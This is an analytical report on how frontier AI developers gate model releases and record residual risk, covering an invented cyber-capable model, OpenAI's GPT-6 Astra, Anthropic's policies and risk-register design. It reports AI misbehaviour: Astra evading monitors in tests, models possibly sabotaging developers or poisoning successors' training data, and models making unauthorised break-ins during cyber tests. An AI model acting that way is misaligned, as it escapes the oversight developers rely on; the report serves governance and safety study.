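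The developer applies the rule to each threat separately, so a reassuring biology result doesn't offset a worrying cyber one. The developer then takes the strictest release action that any threat requires.

If safeguards fail their tests because of a gap the developer can close, the developer strengthens them and tests again, delaying the release if the fix takes longer than the schedule allows. A delay should last until the developer meets a stated condition, such as a round of attacks in which experts fail to get past the safeguards, because the work may be unfinished on a fixed date. Restricted access suits a model whose dangerous ability is also useful to defenders, or one whose safeguards are too new for public release. A few hundred known customers are easier to monitor than millions of strangers, though one of them may still be careless or dishonest.

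Restricting a model to internal use protects against outsiders who would misuse the product, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking the weights. It is also a poor response to a model that might sabotage its developer, because such a model can do the most damage inside the company. If no safeguard would reduce the risk enough, the developer should not release the model at all, and if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, the developer should also stop using it internally.

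### The decision on M-2.1

Because M-2.1 may have reached the alert threshold, it needs closer assessment before the release decision. Suppose outside specialists test it on a full copy of a water utility's network and find that it sometimes reaches the control network, but shuts down the plant and alerts the operators whenever it tries to change a setting. The specialists think a patient group with better tools might avoid that. They can't say whether the model has reached the capability threshold, so the finding is "cannot be ruled out", and the developer applies the full safeguards.

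None of the 300 attempts in the safeguard tests succeeded. But the attempts came from only 30 templates, so the upper bound on the success rate could be anywhere from 1 to 9.5 per cent. Suppose the developer had decided beforehand that the bound must be below 2 per cent. M-2.1 would then pass only if the attempts were close to independent, and the team has no evidence that they were.

The developer therefore delays the public release and hires experts to attack the safeguards with their own methods. If the attacks fail, the developer releases a public version that blocks help with entering control networks and operating industrial equipment. Utilities and security firms the developer has vetted can get that help under monitoring without waiting for the public release, because their access doesn't depend on the classifier. The developer does not release the weights.

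Under this arrangement, a small utility that nobody has vetted gets a less useful tool than a large utility does, even though it may need the help more.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through a similar sequence with GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

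On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been one level lower, at High. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

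On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, after setting stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and said it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later with limits on cyber work. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw by attacking it. A small group of testers got access for advanced work first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue.

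OpenAI published evidence about what Astra can do and whether anything would stop it from doing harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model, added some results on the second question, and one of them counted against release.

| Evidence | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on ExploitBench | Capability | Astra may have seen the flaws in training |
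| Attacks on 20 newer flaws, during which Astra found and used two that nobody had reported | Capability | Few tasks |
| Expert-led break-ins to a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Capability | Hard to repeat |
| Refusal of 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreaks | Safeguards against misuse | Covers the model alone, without classifiers |
| No attacks on decoy targets planted around its tasks | The model's own conduct | One unusual kind of task |
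| About half as many serious misconduct flags as Sol in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | The model's own conduct | Depends on what the monitors can see |
| Ability to evade monitors in some tests that told it to do so | Monitoring; counts against release | May not reflect ordinary use |

The last two rows should be read together because, if the monitors relied on the models' reasoning, flags may have fallen partly because Astra reveals less than Sol does, not because it behaves better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra's conduct improved, including the decoy test, and it now monitors all outside use of Astra with tools. But it came to rely more on monitoring while its evidence that monitoring works was getting weaker.

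OpenAI largely determined the model's capability from test results and expert work, but it still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system meant the model could attack "many" critical systems. That judgement was cautious, since a mistake would only have led to unnecessary safeguards.

The decision that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm needed more judgement, and a mistake there would be dangerous. Most of the published safeguard results compare Astra with Sol. They show that Astra refuses more and misbehaves less, but Astra is also much better at breaking into computers, so fewer failures could still cause more harm. A comparison with a standard set in advance would have been more convincing. OpenAI also published the details only on the day of release, in the system card, so most outsiders could not challenge its reasoning beforehand.

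OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In August, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This was consistent with the framework because OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed that the model had reached that level, but a developer that treated "cannot be ruled out" as "reached" would have stopped more of the work.

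### Mythos, Model 2 and the November delays

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 largely because of its cyber abilities, although its policy has no threshold for cyberattack. Cyber tests gave Anthropic strong reasons to do this, but no rule linked a test score to the decision, so Anthropic used broader judgement.

For biology, by contrast, the capability finding determined the minimum safeguards. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having passed the threshold for known weapons, and it has committed to keeping at least its "ASL-3" protections for such models. These include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model weights.

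In August, Anthropic said that it had no plans to release Model 2, the stronger model that it was already using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Test results do not seem to have driven this decision, so Model 2 is a poor example of a release gate at work. Axios quotes the company as saying that the model was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. The decision also left the risk from internal use in place. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

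On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed three more delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

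The third delay concerned a model that Anthropic had not yet trained. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Some news reports, including Johnson's, described this as a six-week release delay. A risk register should record release pauses and training delays separately, because the release pause ends when the classifiers improve, while the training delay depends on Anthropic's progress on security and alignment.

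Only the release pause seems to have followed from a finding that something fell short. That finding was about a safeguard, not a capability, and Anthropic had set the standard itself. Anthropic limited internal use as a precaution while testing continued. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company's leaders to judge whether the progress is sufficient.

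*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares closed up 15.9 per cent that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

### Who decides and who can make an exception

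At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on the resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of the company's investors. The other companies arrange this differently, and Microsoft described its process in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025.

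| Company | Who makes the final decision | How it handles exceptions | How it treats benefits and competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if risk from other companies' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | Explains whether benefits justify the risks; may take competitors' risk into account |
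| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but must say so publicly | Asks whether safeguards sufficiently reduce severe harm; competitors matter mainly through the exception |
| Google DeepMind | The responsible corporate governance body | That body can accept the residual risk of a low-risk deployment without a full assessment | Asks whether residual risk is acceptable; said in 2025 that following its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
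| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Pauses development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Requires that a model's marginal benefits outweigh its residual risk; considers what the model adds to tools already available |

At all four companies, the people who decide on release also share responsibility for the business. That is hard to avoid, because only senior executives can delay a major product, but it makes the rules for exceptions more important. Anthropic requires its board to approve any use of the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, which is the argument a company can most easily abuse. The board and the Trust learn of other decisions only after the executives have approved the report.

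The developer of M-2.1 could adopt a stricter rule for exceptions. Nobody responsible for the launch would be allowed to approve one. Each exception would have to name the condition the model failed, and it would have to expire. Any exception that relies on competitors' behaviour would go to the board.

The developer should weigh a model's benefits when deciding on release, particularly for cyber models, because the ability that helps an attacker break into a system can help a defender repair it first. It should count benefits to the public but not its own profit, because other people bear most of the residual risk. It should also ask whether restricted access would provide most of those benefits at less risk. For M-2.1, restricted access probably would, since the people with the best reason to ask about water-control systems are a fairly small group.

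The argument from competitors' risk is harder to deal with. Suppose five companies each sell a model that gives criminals the same help. Withdrawing any one model would change little, so each company can truthfully say that its own adds almost no risk, even though the five models together create all of the risk. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If the company relies on such an argument when the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits are, and what it has done to seek regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

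### Fixed gates or overall judgement

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the company's implied promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting model weights from theft by the most capable governments is now a recommendation for the industry.

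Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. A control that looks essential two years ahead may turn out to add little, and a company bound to it would use money and staff that could reduce risk elsewhere.

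The new policy still contains two promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

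Critics accused Anthropic of going back on its word. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its promise look more binding than it was. They agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. The old policy had always contained an escape clause, which in 2023 applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

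It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it, since by the company's own account the situation that would have tested the promise never came. But critics have reason to be unimpressed by the distinction, because a promise to pause is useful only when a company would lose a lot by pausing. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders can't rely on it.

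Williams and Freund were also rather negative about the change at first, but their view improved as they studied it. They compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which by its own reasoning would have left the lead to less careful companies.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
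- It could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks.

They prefer the last of these. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any developer that uses fixed gates has the same problem. This is another argument for treating "cannot be ruled out" like "reached", since a developer that gains nothing from doubt has less reason to prolong it.

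Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that it mostly assesses its own work, and that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They suggest, for instance, that Anthropic could have required board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

Some critics object to more than the change of policy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the company's best practices "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, neither a gate nor a careful judgement would help much, because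 the standard behind both would be too low.

The decisions of 2026 don't settle which approach is better. Anthropic delayed models in November although no binding gate required it to, so judgement alone can lead a company to hold back. OpenAI's threshold led it to pause work on Astra within hours of an uncertain finding, and an open-ended debate about overall risk might not have had that result. But outsiders see the delays that companies announce, not the cases where executives looked at similar evidence and went ahead.

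If unilateral release gates are hard to keep because of competition, binding every developer would solve much of the problem. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the simplest version, only public pressure would hold companies to the scheme.

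Amodei now wants legislation to do something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes proposals for speed limits on AI that improves itself, and ABC News reports that he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still considers a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's own logic required it to press harder for regulation, and this essay partly does so.

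A single developer can treat the release decision as it treats the tests, keeping a core fixed and leaving the rest to judgement. Before running the tests on M-2.1, the developer names the default safeguards and the people who must sign off on the release. Anyone who wants to depart from the default has to make the case for it, and the developer holds the release until they do. A determined chief executive could still change the rule, but the change would at least be visible.

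### Joining test results to a decision with a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The writer starts with the overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Setting out each step lets readers dispute it. If the developer published only a list of test scores, readers would have to guess how it got from the scores to its decision.

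The finding on capability determines what kind of argument the developer needs. If M-2.1 were clearly below the threshold, the case could rest on the claim that the model can't give a criminal group enough help to matter. Because the developer can't rule out that ability, the case has to assume that M-2.1 has it and rest on the safeguards. An invented outline for the planned release might look like this:

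| Claim | Evidence | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| The public version rarely gives help with the steps where the group gets stuck | 300 attempts without success, and a new round of expert attacks | Delay the public release; vetted customers keep their access |
| Vetted customers won't misuse the help or let others use their accounts | Identity checks, monitoring and a trial with a few customers | Reduce the number of customers or withdraw the feature |
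| A criminal group can't steal the weights | Attempts by hired attackers to break into the developer's own systems | Restrict internal use until the security improves |
| The developer would notice a successful attack on the safeguards and respond in time | A rehearsal in which staff have to detect and close a planted jailbreak | Delay, or release to fewer customers |

The last column connects the argument to the decision. A developer that fills it in before the evidence arrives can't easily explain away a failure. The table also shows where the case is incomplete. CY-4 supports none of these four claims, because it tests capability and the developer has already assumed the worst about that, so running it again would not make the release any safer.

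A safety case is usually less certain than its individual claims. If the developer is 95 per cent confident in each of four independent claims, and all four must hold, its confidence in the whole case should be about 81 per cent (0.95⁴). The remaining 19 per cent is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a catastrophe, which would also require someone to exploit the weakness. An executive who hears "95 per cent" for each claim may well assume that the figure applies to the whole case.

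The people who write a safety case usually know which conclusion their employer would like. The developer should therefore ask someone else to attack the argument before the decision, and give the executives that person's objections along with the case. Anthropic does something like this with its Risk Reports. It asks staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and sends their comments with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

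Outside review is less certain. Anthropic guarantees it only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers get 30 days to comment, but the executives don't have to wait for them. Evaluators who work inside the company could raise objections sooner. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Such evaluators would be most useful if they could see a draft of the safety case while the company can still run another test or postpone the launch.

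## Recording residual risk in the register

By the time a developer releases a model, it has test run records, a safety case and an approval, often stored in different places. The risk register links them. When the team assesses the next model, it should be able to look up what risk the developer accepted last time, what evidence the decision relied on, and whether that evidence still holds.

### What an entry contains

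NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), the guide with the severed cable, describes a template with twelve fields. They are an identifier, priority, description, category, likelihood, impact, exposure (likelihood and impact combined), the type, cost and description of the response, an owner and a status. NIST expects organisations to add or drop fields. Its template has no field for residual risk, because NIST treats the register as an input to the decision on how to respond, but an organisation that updates the register afterwards can add one. An AI developer should do so, and it needs a few more fields besides:

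| Field | What to enter | Nearest NIST field |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that never changes and that nobody reuses | Risk identifier |
| Scenario | Who causes the harm, how, through what weakness, and what they damage | Risk description |
| Inherent rating | The risk if the model had no safeguards | Likelihood, impact and exposure |
| Safeguards and evidence | Each measure, with the run record that tested it | Response description |
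| Residual rating | The risk with the safeguards that exist today, not those planned | Optional addition |
| Uncertainty | A range, and what it rests on | None |
| Owner | The person who has to keep the entry correct | Risk owner |
| Acceptance decision | Who accepted the risk, when, and for which release | Response type, if the response is to accept |
| Expiry date | When the acceptance lapses | None |
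| Conditions for reopening | Events that force a new decision before the expiry date | None |

The identifier has to be stable because names change. In February 2026, Anthropic titled the first threat in its Risk Report "Sabotage". In August, it called the corresponding section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". The two sections overlap heavily, but anyone comparing their ratings has to work out whether they cover the same risk.

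The inherent rating also needs a fixed baseline. Under NIST's cycle, once an organisation has put its response in place, the new situation becomes the starting point for the next round. That suits a company looking for its next improvement, but in a register that compares model releases, this year's "inherent" rating would already include the effect of last year's classifier, and readers couldn't see how much the classifier reduced the risk.

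An entry should be short enough for an executive to read. NIST suggests keeping the assumptions, schedules and names of everyone involved in a separate *risk detail record*. Its companion guide, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), contains an example. The safety case for the invented model M-2.1 would go in the risk detail record.

### Who may accept a risk

The US military matches the seniority of the person who accepts a risk to the size of the risk. Conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association, NDIA (2015), quote the Defense Department rule that then applied alongside the system-safety standard MIL-STD-882E:

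- **High risk:** the Component Acquisition Executive, who heads purchasing for a service such as the Army.
- **Serious risk:** an official at the level of Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes.
- **Medium or low risk:** the manager of the programme itself.

The standard also requires a representative of the users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, according to AcqNotes. In the military, the users are often the people whom the equipment might injure. A frontier AI developer has no equivalent representative, because most of the people its models might harm have no connection to it. A board committee with the power to refuse the risk is a weak substitute. An outside reviewer with the same power would be better, though few companies would agree to one.

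Since March 2007, the US Department of Defense has also required someone to accept a risk before a system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. According to NDIA slides on the revision, this is why MIL-STD-882E dropped the term "residual risk". The previous edition had defined the term as the risk left after engineers had used or exhausted every means of reducing it, but a system might injure someone in a trial long before that point.

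An AI developer can keep the term "residual risk" if it rates the risk that exists when exposure begins. For M-2.1, this means the developer must accept the risk separately for internal use, vetted customers and the public release. It must also accept the risk of running the cyber tests, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

### Linking risks, releases and tests

A register kept as a single table becomes unmanageable because each release affects many risks that other releases also affect. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one set of weights. Anthropic assessed both in a single September 2026 system card, where it updated its conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment.

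Database designers deal with this by adding a link table. The developer keeps separate tables of risks, releases, run records and decisions. A row in the link table joins one item from each, and means that this decision about this risk, for this release, relied on this run. An invented extract might look like this:

| Risk | Release | Run record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYB-03, attack on a water utility | M-2.0, public | CY4-0061 | D-22 |
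| MIS-01, model escapes its developer's control | M-2.1, internal use | CY4-0112 | D-38 |
| CYB-03 | M-2.1, vetted customers | CY4-0112 | D-40 |
| CYB-03 | M-2.1, public | CY4-0112 | D-44 |
| CYB-03 | M-2.1, public | SG-0046 (safeguard test) | D-44 |
| CYB-03 | M-2.1 Mini, public | CY4-0112 | D-47 |
| CYB-03 | M-2.1 Mini, public | CY4-0131 | D-47 |

Suppose somebody discovers that the scoring code in CY-4 at commit d03b counted some successful attacks as failures. Every run record lists the commit, so a short query in SQL, the standard language for databases, finds each release that relied on the faulty code:

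```sql
SELECT DISTINCT links.release, links.risk, links.decision
FROM links
JOIN run_records ON run_records.run_id = links.run_id
WHERE run_records.suite_commit = 'd03b';
```

The query returns four results: M-2.1's internal use, its release to vetted customers, its public release, and M-2.1 Mini. It leaves out M-2.0 because the decision on that model relied on a run with older code.

Without the link table, staff would probably miss M-2.1 Mini, a cheaper model that the developer released based partly on M-2.1's results. Its own run, CY4-0131, used later code without the fault, so a search of the run records for "M-2.1 Mini" would find nothing wrong.

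The query works only if staff add a row for every result they rely on, including results borrowed from another model. The developer can enforce this by blocking any release decision that has no links. It can base part of the database on the machine-readable templates for the register and the risk detail record that NIST (2020) published with the earlier edition of its guide.

### Why a test score is not a probability of harm

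M-2.1 solved 52 per cent of the tasks in CY-4, but this doesn't mean that an attack on a water utility has a 52 per cent chance of success, let alone that a disaster has a 52 per cent chance of happening. To estimate the chance of a disaster, the developer needs several other quantities, and the tests bear on only some of them. All the values here are invented:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Main evidence |
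|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups a year that attack a water utility with an AI model's help | 5 | 16 | 50 | Police and industry reports |
| Share of those groups that use M-2.1 | 20% | 40% | 80% | Guess based on market share |
| Chance that such a group gets useful help despite the safeguards | 1% | 5.5% | 30% | Safeguard tests |
| Chance that the help turns a failed attack into a successful one | 0.5% | 2.2% | 10% | CY-4 and the specialists' tests |
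| Chance that a successful attack is catastrophic | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Judgement of water engineers |

Multiplying the middle values of the five estimates gives about one catastrophe every 13,000 years. Multiplying the high values would be too pessimistic, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The team can estimate a rough range by assuming that each quantity has a 90 per cent chance of lying between its low and high values, and that the errors are independent and lognormal (they form a bell curve on a scale where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor). The combined 90 per cent range then runs from about 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 390 a year. The mean is about 1 in 1,300, roughly ten times the middle estimate, because cases in which several quantities are near their high values contribute most of the expected harm.

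If M-2.1 had scored 70 per cent on CY-4, the team might have doubled its estimate of how often the model's help makes the difference. It would have had no reason to change its estimates of the number of criminal groups or the damage a successful attack does.

### Words, matrices and numbers

The simplest way to rate a risk is with a word such as "low". This takes little work and avoids implying more precision than anyone has. But two executives can agree that a risk is low when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. Words also can't be added up, so ten "low" risks might make a low or a high total.

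A *risk matrix* combines a category for likelihood with one for severity. NDIA slides reproduce the one in MIL-STD-882E:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

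Matrices are weakest for the rare and extreme harms that matter most here. An improbable catastrophe gets the same rating as an improbable marginal harm, and under the 2015 rule the programme manager could accept either. The top severity category is also so broad that it would include both a faulty ejector seat and an engineered pandemic, because one death is enough to make a hazard catastrophic under the standard.

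Category boundaries can cause a risk matrix to rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix puts 100 to 1,000 deaths in one severity category and divides likelihood at 1 per cent a year. A 1.1 per cent chance of 110 deaths then rates higher than a 0.9 per cent chance of 900 deaths, although the second risk has almost seven times as many expected deaths. Staff can also lower a rating by splitting a risk. If they replaced one cyber entry with ten, one for each industry, each would be about a tenth as likely and might fall into a lower likelihood category, even though the total risk would be unchanged.

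Some companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. If each step stands for a tenfold increase, a moderate risk that scores 3 for both has the same expected loss as a rare disaster that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. But multiplying the scores ranks the moderate risk higher, at 9 points to 5.

Defenders of matrices can reply that numbers are no better when the inputs are guesses. The top of the range for M-2.1 is about 1,100 times the bottom, and an executive who sees only "1 in 1,300" may trust that figure far too much. A matrix also doesn't have to rank risks precisely if its purpose is to decide who looks at them. The military matrix has some protection built in, because a catastrophic hazard never rates below medium unless engineers eliminate it.

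These are good replies for ordinary hazards, where a misrated risk usually shows up as a run of small accidents. A developer can't wait for accidents to show that it has misrated a catastrophic risk. It should make the numerical estimate, state the range, and then label the result with a term it has defined in advance. Severity alone should determine who can accept the risk, so that a product manager can't accept a possible catastrophe because its probability is low.

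### The entry for M-2.1

Suppose the expert attacks on M-2.1's safeguards have now taken place. Three teams each spent two weeks on the release version, and none got useful help with an attack. The developer then went ahead with the public release. It had defined "low" beforehand as a mean estimate below 1 in 10,000 a year, "moderate" as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and "high" as anything above that. The invented entry would read:

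| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CYB-03; open |
| Scenario | A criminal group of modest skill uses M-2.1 to get from a water utility's office network into its control network and tampers with the pumps and valves, with catastrophic results |
| Capability finding | Cannot be ruled out. CY-4 score of 52%; upper bound of 64.8% with all allowances, against an alert threshold of 60% (run CY4-0112). In specialists' tests, the model sometimes reached the control network but shut down the plant when it changed a setting |
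| Inherent rating | High: mean of about 1 in 130 a year, assuming that every group gets the help it asks for |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals; classifier for control networks and industrial equipment; vetting and monitoring of customers with wider access; security of the weights, which the developer will not release |
| Evidence for safeguards | No successes in 300 attempts from 30 templates; upper bound between 1% and 9.5%, so the 2% condition is not met (run SG-0046). No successes in three expert campaigns (runs SG-0051 to SG-0053) |
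| Residual rating | Moderate: mean of about 1 in 1,300 a year |
| Uncertainty | 90% range from 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 390, based mostly on judgement. The upper end is in the "high" band |
| Owner | Head of misuse prevention |
| Acceptance decisions | D-40, 12 January: release to vetted customers. D-44, 16 February: public release, as an exception to the 2% condition. Board risk committee approved both |
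| Expiry date | 16 August, or the release of M-2.2 if that comes earlier |
| Conditions for reopening | A published way past the classifier; any change to the classifier or its cut-off; a fault in a linked run; a new tool that helps with network attacks; evidence that somebody used M-2.1 against a utility; suspected theft of the weights |

The inherent and residual ratings use the same calculation, except that the inherent rating is calculated with a 100 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. The developer therefore credits its safeguards with reducing risk about tenfold, and most of the evidence for this is that attacks failed.

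Three campaigns without a success are compatible with a success rate as high as 63 per cent for similar teams. The developer used 30 per cent as its high value because the criminal group would be less skilled than the experts and would keep losing its accounts. That reasoning is plausible, but no test supports the exact figure, so the detail record should label it a judgement.

The rating also depends on which average the developer uses. The median estimate of 1 in 13,000 would have made the residual risk "low". A developer that hadn't decided beforehand to use the mean could have picked whichever average gave the lower rating.

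Many people would refuse to accept a 1 in 1,300 annual chance of a catastrophe from one product in one scenario, but might not have questioned the same risk recorded as "moderate".

### Evaluation failure as a separate risk

In CYB-03, only the uncertainty field covers the possibility that CY-4 is wrong. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes an illustrative register that lists evaluation failure as a separate risk. In an internal audit, staff who are independent of management check a company's controls and report to its board.

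A separate entry for evaluation failure makes sense because one bad test can undermine several ratings at once. In the invented link table, three releases and the decision on internal use all relied on run CY4-0112. If each entry just had a somewhat wider range, nobody would see that the ranges could all be wrong for the same reason. The owner of the separate entry can count how many decisions depend on each test suite and focus on checking the suites that support the most decisions.

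It could also affect what auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues describe an approach in which auditors base their plan on the organisation's main risks, so a company that leaves evaluation failure out of its register may never send anyone to check its tests.

Including evaluation failure in a risk total could count the same risk twice. A faulty test harms nobody directly, and the developer may already have widened the range for CYB-03 to allow for one. The developer should therefore leave evaluation failure out of any total.

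Gomez and colleagues also compare how quickly audit findings go out of date. Findings about a model's abilities and classifiers go out of date fastest, because jailbreaks and prompting methods keep changing. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and those about board oversight last longest. Expiry dates in the register can follow the same order. Six months may be too long for a finding that a model resisted jailbreaks, and needlessly short for one about who approves releases.

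### Anthropic's Risk Reports

No frontier developer appears to publish its actual register. The nearest public counterpart is Anthropic's Risk Report.

The August 2026 edition covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm might come about, what its models can do, what precautions it takes and how much risk it thinks remains. These correspond fairly well to the main fields of a register. The section on misalignment also assesses eight specific pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and lists ways the analysis could be wrong. Cyberattack is not one of the core threats, which Mowshowitz finds odd, so the report has no equivalent of CYB-03.

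Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its precautions fail to prevent. For each type of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that the problem exists by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm the precautions would miss. But Anthropic expresses these factors in terms such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic rates one component, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so by Anthropic's own definition the overall rating could hardly have been "very low".

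In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 Risk Report kept "very low". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview the same rating but added that its risk was higher than for previous models. The August report changed the rating to "low".

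A series of incidents in cyber tests prompted the change. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by Claude models. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The Risk Report covers events up to 15 July. Both disclosures came after that date but before Anthropic published the report on 14 August.

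The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In the September system card, Anthropic likewise attributes the change to "increased uncertainty".

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but thinks the incidents weakened Anthropic's argument more than Anthropic acknowledges. Much of that argument depends on Anthropic noticing if a model misbehaves. In these tests, Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old transcripts, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The objection is strong, though Anthropic monitors ordinary internal use more closely than it monitored those tests.

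The two changes in 2026 show why a register needs a separate field for uncertainty. In April, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk but kept the same rating. In August, it raised the rating even though the estimate had hardly changed, because it was less sure of the estimate. Someone who saw only the one-word ratings would have missed the April increase and thought the August change reflected a higher estimate.

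The register also needs a separate field for the threshold finding, because a single rating cannot record both the level of risk and whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had found too little support for the February rating of "very low" on automated research. Anthropic then gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

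METR had much less to work with on misalignment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

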